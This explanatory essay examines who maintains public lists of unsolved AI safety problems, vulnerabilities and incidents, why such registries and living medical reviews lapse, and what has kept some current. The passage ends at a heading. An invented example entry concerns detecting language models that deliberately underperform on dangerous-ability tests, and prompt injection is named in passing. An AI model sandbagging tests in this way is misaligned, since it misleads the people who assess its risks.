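# Who keeps lists of unsolved AI safety problems up to date, and why such lists lapse

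## What these lists are and what keeping them current involves

A registry is a public list of separately identified entries that someone commits to keeping current. People who work on AI safety use registries to find unsolved research problems, dangers nobody can yet test for, and known ways of attacking AI systems. A registry's steward is the person or body that decides what goes into it and answers for its accuracy. Upkeep is the steward's recurring work of adding, checking, correcting, merging and retiring entries.

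Some of these lists begin as a research paper and a promise to maintain a version online. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unresolved questions about how organisations should manage the risks of the most capable AI systems, and announces a "living online repository" to go with the survey. How much work it takes to keep such a repository current depends on what an entry is.

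### Kinds of list

The most tightly defined entry is a numbered flaw. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the worldwide list of publicly disclosed software flaws, gives each flaw a permanent identifier so that suppliers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an assigner deciding whether there are two flaws or one considers whether they are "Independently Fixable", meaning that an engineer could repair either without the other. Products that share the faulty code share one identifier. If the assigner cannot tell whether two issues are separable, both issues get a single identifier.

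An attack technique is more general. It is a method that attackers use repeatedly against different products. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit, describes its ATT&CK registry as a knowledge base of such methods "grounded in real-world observations". According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise part of ATT&CK alone contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. No single repair removes a technique, so its entry stays as long as attackers use it.

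Other lists rank risks. OWASP, a volunteer-led foundation, publishes lists that rank broad classes of risk such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI model will read. Moving one entry up moves another down, so editors have to revise a ranked list as a whole.

Each entry in an incident registry is an event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and they separate the incident from the reports about it. A second newspaper story or a later lawsuit goes into the database as another report on the same incident. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a propaganda campaign with many outputs, which counts as one incident if it had common operators, infrastructure and aims, and as several if those differed.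 *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, treats some uncertainty in the records as unavoidable.

Lists of flaws, techniques, risks and incidents record things that someone has observed or judged likely, while lists of missing tests and open research problems record what is absent. An evaluation gap is a risk or behaviour that has no adequate test, or whose test no longer distinguishes between models because they all score alike. A research gap is a safety question that someone has stated and judged important but nobody has answered. Either kind of entry can become false without any sign on the page, because someone can publish the missing test or answer elsewhere and have no reason to tell the list's steward.

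### Why an open problem is harder to track than a flaw

Mathematics has a well-documented example of such a list. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts this history. By 17 October 2026 the list held 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, according to the tracking site *Erdős problems in the AI era*. "Solved" has a sharper meaning in mathematics than in most of AI safety, so deciding which problems are solved is likely to be harder for AI safety lists than for Bloom's.

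Open problems have no equivalent of the separate-repair test to show where one ends and the next begins. Erdős sometimes worded a question ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Two lists may word the same problem differently, and one entry may contain several questions. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gathered 12,151 open-problem records from 62 collections and kept the duplicates to preserve the problems as their sources gave them.

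An entry that bundles several questions can also be partly solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research agent on the 700 problems that Bloom's site marked open in December 2025. The agent produced seemingly new results on four, and on two of those it answered only one of several questions. Yao and colleagues label such cases "partially-solved", and 354 of their records have that label. A single source supplied 304 of them, more likely because it tracks partial progress than because its problems are unusual.

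Keeping a list current also involves deciding when a problem is solved. Human graders reached a firm verdict on 200 of the agent's answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a faulty wording or a misreading of the problem, which often made it trivial. Feng and colleagues point out that proof-checking software does not help here, because it checks only the statement someone gives it.

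Of the 13 good answers, nine were to problems that mathematicians had already solved. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had solved one of them, apparently without its authors noticing. At least nine of the 700 problems were therefore wrongly labelled open, and there may be more, because the agent could expose a wrong label only on a problem it managed to answer. Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in practice means at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one, so the label reflects what a search found at a particular time. Bloom also warns in a disclaimer that there may be literature he doesn't know about.

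A steward can avoid much of this by choosing problems with clear-cut answers. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, accepts only answers that a program can check, but few questions in AI safety allow that. Ziosi and colleagues caution that their "problems" include persistent challenges that organisations will always have to manage, and disagreements in which each approach has its advantages. Such entries have no point at which they count as solved, so a steward can only describe where they stand at a given time.

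### The upkeep tasks

Upkeep breaks down into seven tasks, in roughly this order.

1. Finding candidates. Some stewards wait for submissions and others go looking. Erdős's questions lay scattered across more than 1,000 papers, and Yao and colleagues registered 71 separate sources. The task recurs for as long as the field produces anything new.

2. Deciding scope. The steward writes a rule and then applies it to every candidate. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They normally turn away service outages, however many people complain, because inconvenience is not harm.

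3. Removing duplicates. Before opening a new incident, the same editors search existing summaries, system names, locations, case names and distinctive phrases. Each new entry gives the next editor more to search.

4. Assigning a stable identifier, a permanent code that other documents and tools can cite. An assigner can reserve a CVE code before publishing any details, as the NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, explains. When incident editors merge two records, they redirect the retired number to the surviving one, so that old citations still work.

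5. Checking status. CVE assigners should update a record when something material changes, such as the arrival of a fix, though the rules let them weigh the cost of an update against the record's age and the value of the new information. For Bloom's list the labour is split: he wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* in February 2026 that the status comes from a wiki that others can edit, while he sets the open-or-solved colour by hand. Yao and colleagues label 46% of their records "unassessed", mostly because the original lists assert no current status. Even their "open" label repeats a source's claim, which they did not check themselves.

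6. Retiring entries. MITRE revokes an ATT&CK entry when another entry replaces it and deprecates one that has no replacement. Retirement can be premature: the October 2026 release restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared nine versions earlier. An assigner who rejects a published CVE record has to give an explanation.

7. Publishing versions. MITRE brought out version 19 of ATT&CK in April 2026 and version 20 in October, each with a log of changes, so that users could see which of their own documents to revise.

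Assigning the identifier is the only one of these tasks that a steward finishes once for each entry. Setting the scope rule and entry format is also mostly one-off work, with occasional revision. The other tasks recur. The work of finding, scoping and deduplicating grows with the number of new candidates, while status checking grows with the number of entries already on the list. A registry that adds 50 open problems a year, closes none and checks every one annually makes 50 checks in its first year and 250 in its fifth.

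Stewards limit how much of this work they do. Atherton and McGregor say new incidents should list the AI systems involved, but they do not require an editor who opens an old incident for another reason to research that information. The editor adds it if the evidence is already clear, and otherwise leaves it for a planned audit.

### An invented entry, 18 months on

The entry below and the events in the right-hand column are invented. The entry's steward wrote it on 2 June 2025, and nobody has looked at it since.

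| Field | As written, 2 June 2025 | The position on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | No method reliably shows whether a language model is deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities. | Doubtful for models whose internal workings testers can inspect; still true for the rest. |
| Evidence that it is open | A search of two preprint servers found four proposed methods, each tested only by its inventors. | A fifth method appeared in November 2025, and two other teams have reproduced its results. |
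| Date last checked | 2 June 2025 | Unchanged. The foot of the page reads "2026", because the website's software fills in the year. |
| Responsible person | J. Marlow, postdoctoral researcher | Marlow's contract ended in January 2026, and messages to the listed address bounce. |
| Condition for closing | Two independent teams each catch at least 90% of underperforming models, with at most 5% false alarms, in three model families. | The fifth method meets the condition, on three model families that their developers have since withdrawn. |

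The entry was accurate when Marlow wrote it, but a doctoral student who trusts it in December 2026 may spend months devising a method that already exists, and a funder may pay for the work. The closing condition does not specify whether success on withdrawn models counts, though it seemed exact. Marlow has gone, so another steward would have to decide. They could reasonably mark the problem partly solved, or close it and open a narrower one about newer models.

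Neglect can also leave a problem wrongly listed as solved. If the steward had closed the entry in early 2026 and never returned to it, a later generation of models might defeat the method and the entry would stay closed. The CVE rules allow for the same kind of reversal in software, where growth in computing power can turn a once-safe encryption method into a flaw.

The "last checked" date limits the damage, because a reader who notices it can discount the rest. But many readers will not notice it, and those who do must repeat the search themselves. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written proof of Erdős Problem 333, which Bloom's site listed as open. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," Barreto wrote, according to Quanta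 Magazine. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and most arduous step of their project was checking whether the agent's solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem.

### Four ways a list can fail

A registry disappears when its pages go offline. Anyone who follows a citation to one of its entries finds nothing, so the failure is at least obvious. Archived copies reduce the harm, and the CVE Program recommends that assigners either keep old web addresses working, for example through redirects, or deposit the pages they cite with a service such as the Internet Archive.

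A registry lapses when it stays online but nobody checks its entries any more, as happened with Marlow's. This is hard to see from outside because the page looks the same after the steward leaves. To guard against it, the CVE Program requires every assigner to keep a current contact who answers promptly. An automatic reply does not count, and the program recommends naming at least two people or addresses.

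The third failure is a backlog of entries received but not yet processed. It can happen while the steward is still hard at work, because it grows whenever candidates arrive faster than editors can process them. The published entries may all be sound, but a user who searches for a recent flaw and finds nothing cannot tell whether nobody has reported it or the report is still waiting to be processed.

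A registry's categories stop fitting as the field changes, and revising them makes work for users. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK split its "Defense Evasion" category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" that month. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, from the software company Elastic, shows customers how to find every attack-detection rule that still pointed to the old category. If categories are left alone, however, new entries end up under headings that misdescribe them. Epoch AI used to credit each solved problem either to AI working alone or to humans. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label, after several problems were solved by people who directed an AI closely and would probably have failed without it.

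A list can build up a backlog when its categories don't fit what people submit. By 2022, the AI Incident Database had accumulated a queue of submissions that described a danger but no actual event, and so did not meet its definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed a second type of entry, the "issue", to cover these submissions.

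## Why upkeep is underfunded: the economic argument and counts of abandoned databases

A steward with enough staff could prevent most of the failures described above. Economists have a standard reason to expect that users will not pay for those staff, even when the list is worth far more to them than it costs.

### Why each user leaves the bill to others

A free, public list is what economists call a public good, because readers benefit equally whether or not they paid towards it, and one person's reading leaves no less for the next. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend not to provide public goods for themselves, even when every member would gain. One member's contribution is too small to make a noticeable difference, and members benefit whether or not they contribute, so a self-interested member leaves the cost to the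 others. This is called free riding. Olson allowed for exceptions, such as small groups and groups that can compel members to pay or offer contributors a private reward.

Suppose 2,000 researchers use a list of open problems. Upkeep costs $40,000 a year and saves each researcher about an hour of searching, worth $50. The total benefit is $100,000, so the work is worth doing, and if everyone contributed $20, each would be $30 better off. But each researcher has little incentive to contribute. If enough others pay, she gets the $50 benefit either way, and if too few pay, the list lapses and she loses her $20. Her contribution makes a difference only if the fund would otherwise be short by $20 or less. She also has little incentive if the steward does as much upkeep as the money allows, because her $20 then pays for one two-thousandth of the work, which is worth $50 to all the users together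 but only two and a half cents to her. Paying the whole bill herself would leave her $39,950 worse off.

If the users also include a software company that would gain $60,000 a year from a current list, the company can pay the entire bill and still come out $20,000 ahead. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The 2,000 researchers then get upkeep free, but only the upkeep that is worth the money to the company. If rechecking old entries would cost another $20,000 and bring the company $5,000 and the researchers $40,000, the company has no reason to pay for it. If a change in its business cuts the company's gain to $35,000, it has no reason to keep paying alone, although the list is still worth $135,000 a year to its users. The CVE program similarly depends on a single payer, the US government.

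Research funders could pay for upkeep on everyone's behalf, and they do pay for new databases. Grants typically run for three to five years, according to *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016). When a grant ends, an established database has to compete with new projects, often before reviewers who look mainly for innovation. *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) reports a survey of more than 200 database providers, in which over 90% had less than three years' funding secured.

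Academic careers also discourage upkeep. According to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, many databases begin as a doctoral or master's project with no plan for maintenance. The student gets a degree for building the database but no comparable reward for correcting it five years later. The paper calls lapsed databases "zombies" and lists a career move by the creator as one of the causes.

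### When groups do share the cost

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought this kind of argument too gloomy because it treats people as stuck with the rules they start with, whereas real groups can talk and change their rules. She and her colleagues compared case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems from many countries. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, and 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had worked out rules about who could fish where and how much. The pessimistic prediction did hold where people were strangers and had no effective way to communicate.

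Ostrom was mainly explaining how groups avoid overusing a shared resource such as a fishery, but reading a registry entry uses nothing up. Upkeep is more like the labour farmers put into their canals. Several of the conditions she found in long-lasting systems also apply to that kind of work: members contributed in proportion to their benefits, most of them had a say in the rules, and someone answerable to them checked the state of the resource. A registry can meet the last condition by publishing the date each entry was last checked.

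Two of her other conditions fit free public lists badly. She found clear boundaries between legitimate users and everyone else, which these lists do not have. She also found penalties that began mild and grew with repeated offences. A steward cannot penalise an anonymous reader, though a journal or a funder may be able to penalise a negligent steward. Both conditions are easier to meet when a list's users attend the same few conferences than when they are thousands of strangers.

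If Olson is right, databases should be easier to start than to maintain, and should tend to fail when the first grant or the founder's job ends. Those that last should have the support of an institution or a heavy user. If Ostrom's conditions matter too, some should also last because their users organise to maintain them.

### Counts of abandoned databases

Biologists have been publishing free online databases since the early 1990s, long enough for researchers to count how many have survived. Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), whose result Reiser and colleagues cite, checked the databases in a 1997 catalogue. Imker checked those described in the annual database issue of the journal *Nucleic Acids Research*. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest count. *On the abandonment and survival of open source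 projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examines a related question about software.

| Count | Sample | What counted as dead | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwood, Agit and Ellis | 326 biological databases | Dead, as distinct from archived and no longer updated | 18 years from 1997 | 62.3% dead; a further 14% archived |
| Imker | 1,727 molecular biology databases, 1,714 of them on the web | No published web address led to the database | Launches from 1991 to 2016; one check in winter 2016–17 | Availability fell by 3.8% a year; 39.5% of those from 1991–2001 still available |
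| Dowding and colleagues | 118 open, community-run databases in palaeontology and related earth sciences | No further update to the site or data, and no new article | 1970s to 2024 | Nearly 50% inactive within five years; under 15% lasted ten |
| Avelino and colleagues | 1,932 popular software projects | Every main developer had left | Each project's whole history, in yearly steps | 16% lost them all; 41% of those recovered |

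The loss rates differ partly because the studies define loss differently. A loss of 3.8% a year comes to about a fifth in five years, compared with nearly half in palaeontology. Imker counted a database as surviving if it could still be reached, even if it had lapsed years earlier. Dowding and colleagues dated the end of a database from its last sign of activity, so their count includes databases that lapsed as well as those that disappeared.

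The journal may also have helped the databases in Imker's sample last. It publishes update articles, so maintainers can earn a publication for upkeep, and in 2009 its editors announced that senior authors who neglected a database could not publish new papers in the database issue. These measures resemble Olson's private reward and Ostrom's penalty. Imker thinks the policy works, and cites for comparison a 2014 study in which positive replies to requests for the data behind published articles fell by 17% a year. The comparison is loose because the editors also chose databases that looked likely to last.

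Imker did look for lapses among 816 older databases that were still available, searching each site for the date of its last update. Imker excluded dates that software might fill in automatically, so the "2026" at the foot of Marlow's page would not have counted. The search found dates for 434 databases (53%), most often from the latest period, 2016–17. Even these databases may not have been current, because Imker counted any improvement as an update, including a new tutorial or a server upgrade. The other 47% may have been well maintained or entirely neglected.

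Database creation clearly outpaced upkeep. From 2002 to 2016 the journal introduced about 104 new databases a year, while only 105 of all those introduced between 1991 and 2001 were still available. Imker suggests that the figure of 105 may mean either that the stock of long-lived databases is growing slowly, or that the field can support only about 100 of them, so each new one that becomes established must replace an old one.

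In the palaeontology count, losses peaked at five years, which is also the usual length of large research grants from bodies such as the European Research Council. That fits the prediction, though a founder's fixed-term job could produce the same peak. The exact survival figures are uncertain because the body of the paper says 5% of databases lasted more than 15 years, while its abstract implies about 15%. The figures also depend heavily on how the count treats recent launches, since a database launched in 2020 could not have reached ten years by 2024. Still, few of these databases would have met the biologist Gert Vriend's first rule, recorded in *Creating a specialist protein resource network*, which is not to start a database unless you can maintain it for at least ten years.

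Attwood, Agit and Ellis found that most surviving databases had core support from an institution whose main work they served. Those that did not survive had tended to rely on grants. In palaeontology, databases that passed 20 years had often done so without a stable funder, which fits Ostrom's argument better than Olson's. Some merged into larger cooperatives. Neotoma, a database of past ecosystems, is absorbing 34 smaller ones, for example. The Paleobiology Database grew through uploads from hundreds of volunteers. Both still rely on competitive grants.

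Others depended on one or two devoted people with cheap hosting. A single expert maintained the Neptune Sandbox database of marine microfossils, which had funding for only 16 of the years since 1990. A cyberattack on the Berlin museum that hosted the database then cut off public access. Dowding and colleagues blame the museum's weak safeguards on a lack of funding and technical support, and say that copies held elsewhere are helping with the recovery.

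Usefulness seems to matter too. In Imker's sample, 80% of the databases in the top quarter by citations were still available, against 44% in the bottom quarter. Causation may run either way, since a database that keeps working also keeps collecting citations. The biologist Michael Galperin was more optimistic about survival, arguing in a 2008 passage quoted by the Digital Curation Centre that databases with useful content usually survive, if necessary by changing funder or host. By then, only 98 databases had dropped off the journal's list, whose numbering had reached 1,176. However, staying on a list is weak evidence of upkeep. *A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases* found that other registries of databases had either gone stale themselves or gave no date for their last update.

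Some closures do no harm. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, a survey of resources on how proteins bind to other molecules, covers 79 databases, of which 26 were completely unavailable. Owners had closed some of these because another database made them redundant, but in many cases the information was lost. A count of dead addresses doesn't distinguish between the two, and it would also count a merged database as closed if its old address stopped working. All these figures therefore overstate the harm from closures, while counts based on whether a site loads understate the number of lapses.

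### Software projects that lose their developers

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify without charge, has the same free-rider problem as a public list. Avelino and colleagues estimated the "truck factor" of open-source projects, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. They based their estimates on who had written most of the files. The truck factor was one for 57% of the projects and two for another 25%.

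Developers counted as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest change. By that rule, 315 projects had at some point lost all their main developers, and 59% of these losses came in a project's first two years. Of these projects, 128 recovered, usually because one new person took over, most often within a year.

The researchers wrote to these rescuers and received 33 replies. Of the 32 who explained why they had stepped in, 17 said they were using the software themselves. Like the company in the example above, but on a smaller scale, they gained enough from the work to make it worthwhile. The survey reached only people who stepped in, so it doesn't measure how many heavy users did nothing when a project was abandoned. The rescuers' most common difficulty was lack of time. Five also had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, in several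 cases because whoever could grant it had disappeared. Marlow's successor could have the same trouble getting permission to change a website.

The one-year rule can both overcount and undercount abandonment. About 18% of the main developers had at some point taken a break long enough for the rule to misclassify them, then come back. An earlier study of 18 projects, which *Myth* (2024) reviews, found that every core developer took at least one break. Taken literally, the rule also misses a project in which everyone stopped on the same day, because nobody made a later change to measure the absence against. Avelino and colleagues also left out projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained, so 16% may be too low.

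The researchers also excluded "awesome lists", which are collections of recommended links and books on a subject, because they are not software. These lists are the nearest thing to a registry on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects studied. Users notice when a neglected program eventually breaks, but a list can go out of date without any obvious failure, so it may attract fewer people to take it over.

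### A database that lost its grant

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a database about thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory species. Its curators read new papers and record what each gene does. The US National Science Foundation paid for nearly all of this from 1999. In 2009 it renewed the grant but cut it by a quarter each year, so the money ran out in 2013. The foundation and a British research council then paid for a new portal on the same plant. According to *Araport*, the portal was not funded to do intensive human curation of gene function, which was TAIR's main work.

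TAIR's four remaining staff founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to keep the database going. They had already tried asking companies for voluntary sponsorship. They concluded, Reiser and colleagues report, that voluntary payment always lags behind a compulsory fee, "rewarding free riders and penalizing good citizens", which is close to Olson's argument. In January 2014 they began charging for subscriptions. They set each university's price by how much it used TAIR, because some large universities hardly used it while smaller ones with big plant-biology departments used it heavily. This nearly meets Ostrom's condition that costs should match benefits. Within a year subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, nearly as much as TAIR's original budget, and 98% of academic institutions later renewed.

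Open access suffered because newly curated data became free only after a year, and until then non-subscribers could see just a few pages a month. Phoenix made exceptions for students on courses that use TAIR and for the poorest countries. In September 2015, about half of the internet addresses that visited TAIR belonged to subscribing institutions. Visits hardly fell, from 401,471 over ten weeks in autumn 2013 to 392,242 over the same weeks in 2015. But a visit counts even if the visitor hits the paywall, so these figures don't measure how much research went without recent data. They also come from the people who run TAIR and sell the subscriptions.

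TAIR's subscription model has lasted. In August 2025 its subscribers included 220 academic and non-profit institutions and 517 individuals, according to *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026). Curators still update the database every week, though they work through the literature more slowly than at the peak of government funding. People without a subscription can now register for 50 free units a year. Opening a gene's page uses one unit, and downloading a file of recent data uses 25.

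Phoenix also organised a new annotation of the plant's whole genome, without a dedicated grant. More than 100 scientists volunteered. They planned to finish in 14 months but took about 30. TAIR's users were therefore willing to cooperate, but this was a single project with an end, and paid staff trained and coordinated them.

TAIR started with advantages that few registries have. More than 60,000 researchers used it each month, and no other database did the same work. Reiser and colleagues warned in 2016 that a database with a small community might not raise enough from subscriptions, and that charging could stop a new one from growing. The year's delay would also do more damage in a registry of attacks on AI systems, where defenders often need the newest entries most.

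## How fast research surveys go out of date, and what keeps some current

Counts of abandoned databases show how long people maintain a resource, but not how quickly it becomes misleading once they stop. Medical researchers have measured how quickly this happens to systematic reviews, which use a stated method to look for every study of a question and often pool the results. They have also audited living reviews, whose authors commit to adding new studies as they appear.

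### How long a medical review stays sound

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) looked for newer evidence that would have changed 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005. Each review assessed a drug, device or procedure and included only trials that assigned patients to treatments at random or nearly so. A review needed updating if new trials made one of its main results, or any result about deaths, gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. It also needed updating if newer work gave a substantially different picture of how well the treatment worked, revealed a harm, or added a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

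The researchers could follow a review from 1995 for much longer than one from 2005, so simply counting outdated reviews would have made reviews look more durable than they were. They instead used survival analysis, which counts each review only for as long as they could follow it. Suppose 10 of 100 reviews become outdated in their first year. Another 40 are too new to follow any further, and five of the remaining 50 become outdated in their second year. The estimated share still up to date after two years is 90% of 90%, or 81%. Counting 15 outdated reviews out of 100 would give 85%, because it treats the 40 newer reviews as if they had all lasted two years.

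By this method, the median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed updating (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). But 23% needed updating within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% were already out of date when published. Slow publication was part of the reason. Two years after the search for studies ended, only 11% of reviews needed updating, compared with 23% two years after publication.

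Reviews of heart and circulatory disease became outdated at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, and reviews whose original studies disagreed became outdated at about twice the rate of those whose studies agreed. The sample came from a digest for practising doctors, so it may have favoured subjects with more active research. The team also judged the need for updates without help from specialists in each subject.

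Reviewers rarely update at the pace these figures call for. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care, has tried to keep its reviews current since it was founded. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated. For the rest, the median interval between updates was 57.2 months, nearly five years. The 64.3% figure overstates neglect, because it includes reviews from 2023 and 2024 that had hardly had time to need an update. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) avoided that problem by following the 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010, of which 43% had been updated by June 2017.

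Most of those updates changed little. Of the 293 updated reviews, 204 pooled results for a main outcome. Of these, 111 added no new trials to the calculation, and Bashir and colleagues found a changed conclusion in only eight. These results are consistent with the 2007 study, since an effect can shrink by half without reversing a conclusion, and nobody knows whether updating the other 389 reviews would have changed their conclusions. Upkeep is unrewarding because a team usually has to repeat the search to learn whether its conclusion needs to change, and most teams end up confirming what they had already published.

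### Living reviews that stopped

Researchers proposed living reviews in 2014 to remedy this delay. Few appeared until the COVID-19 pandemic, when their number rose sharply, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026). Several groups then checked whether authors had updated their reviews as promised. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury and colleagues, 2023) covered all subjects. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) counted updates to COVID-19 reviews in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) examined Cochrane's reviews in more detail in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*.

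| Audit | Living reviews examined | Updates delivered | Notice to readers that a review had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akl and colleagues | 76, found up to April 2021 | Median of two versions each, including the original; of 19 with a schedule and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times the planned interval without a new version | None in any latest version |
| Heron and colleagues | 97 on COVID-19, found up to November 2022 | 34 updated at least once | No clear statement in any |
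| De Silva and colleagues | All 25 from Cochrane on COVID-19, checked in June 2023 | 12 updated at least once, four of them more than once | 20 still presented as living, seven of which had gone over a year without an update |

The three results are not independent, because the samples overlap. Of the reviews that Akl and colleagues studied, 63% were about COVID-19. De Silva and colleagues cite a separate survey of 213 living reviews on all subjects, which found that 38% had been updated.

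Authors seem to have kept roughly to their timetables until they stopped updating. In Akl and colleagues' sample, the median interval between versions was only 12% longer than planned, though many of the scheduled reviews were long overdue for their next version. Newness alone doesn't explain the missing updates. Heron and colleagues found that authors had updated seven of the nine reviews launched in the first half of 2020, but only seven of the 22 launched in the first half of 2021, all of which were more than a year old.

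A review without updates may still be correct if nothing new has appeared. De Silva and colleagues checked 16 Cochrane reviews of treatment or prevention against a list of trials that an Australian guideline group maintained. Of 241 relevant trials, the reviews had dealt with 118, listed four as awaiting assessment and left out 119. Fifteen of the 16 reviews were missing at least one trial. Of the missing trials, 69 came out after the latest version of the review, and 49 while the review was waiting for publication.

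Most of these review teams believed their conclusions still held, and some said the treatment had dropped out of use. Readers could not check this, because only one of the 20 reviews still presented as living gave them access to studies found since publication. For that review, of the antiviral drug Paxlovid, the team kept a public spreadsheet of its searches.

Some reviews perhaps should not have used the living format. Cochrane recommends it only where a question is a priority for decision-makers, the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to matter. Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance with existing standards*, found that 10 of 23 Cochrane living reviews clearly met these three conditions, and none of 23 randomly chosen reviews from elsewhere did. They judged each review by what its authors explicitly reported, so some teams may have had good reasons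 they did not report.

### Why authors stopped, and why a few did not

De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the 25 Cochrane reviews. As the emergency faded, the authors returned to their usual jobs, and the doctors among them had to fit the reviews around seeing patients. Several teams lost funding and continued with their institutions' money, treating the review as one more research task. One team retired a review because poor studies kept piling up without making it more informative. Others had nothing more to add but could not label the review as finished. Six interviews are too few to show how common each reason was, but most are what one would expect from the economics of free lists.

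Editors caused delays too. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later, after it reorganised its editorial work, were published that quickly. One interviewee described waiting for an update to be published and finding that the next was already under way. The median time from search to publication was 152 days.

Heron and colleagues describe the workload of their own living review on how many people infected with COVID-19 never develop symptoms. The first search, in March 2020, produced 89 records to read, and the fourth, in February 2021, produced 4,213. The core team of seven could not cope and recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to give at least three hours a month. The team also had to train the volunteers and check their work. It published six versions in just over two years and narrowed the question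 during that time.

But workloads vary enormously. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019) studied six pilot projects in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*. Natarajan and colleagues report that authors on those projects spent anywhere from five minutes to 32 hours a month. A living review of a narrow question with few new studies may therefore take little work to maintain. Several of the Cochrane authors hoped that software would take over the repetitive screening, which researchers have since tried giving to language models.

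A few living reviews did keep up frequent updates. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, and the review grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. The organization resembles the heavy user in Olson's theory, since giving countries current advice is part of its job. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane team working on electronic cigarettes that ran monthly searches and published three full updates in two years. The team listed newly found studies in the review's public version history before adding them to the text, so readers could learn of them before the next full update.

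### When to update and when to stop

Cochrane's own policy has become less ambitious with experience. It first asked for an update whenever new evidence appeared, then for one every two years, and later for updates according to need and priority. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, recount this history and conclude that nobody can keep every review current all the time. They recommend deciding case by case:

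1. Ask whether the question still matters to anyone, whether people use the review, and whether its methods were sound. If the question is dead, leave the review alone. If the question matters but the methods were poor, start again.
2. Look for new studies, new information about old ones, and better methods.
3. Judge whether any of these would change the findings or their credibility enough to justify the work.

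An update can be worthwhile even if the findings stay the same, for example when critics would dismiss a review that omitted a large, famous study. In *Updating a review*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) tell authors to publish an update even when a new search finds nothing, because the new search date reassures readers. They say experts still do not agree on how often to update.

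Advice on when to stop updating a review is newer. In *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, Murad, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that no team can update forever. Heron and colleagues advise authors to state in advance what will end the review. Their own review would end when its estimates were stable and unlikely to change, or when the question no longer mattered. The medical journal *The BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue.

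*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) is a reporting standard for living reviews from a large international panel. Under the standard, authors should give their search schedule and their plan for retiring the review, or say that they have no plan. Between versions, they should post a status notice showing whether the review is still active and whether the team has found new studies. A registry could adopt all of this with little effort, provided its publishing software allows it. Cochrane devised labels such as "Up to date" and "No update planned" in 2016 but, according to De Silva and colleagues, never introduced them.

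### Surveys that have lasted for decades

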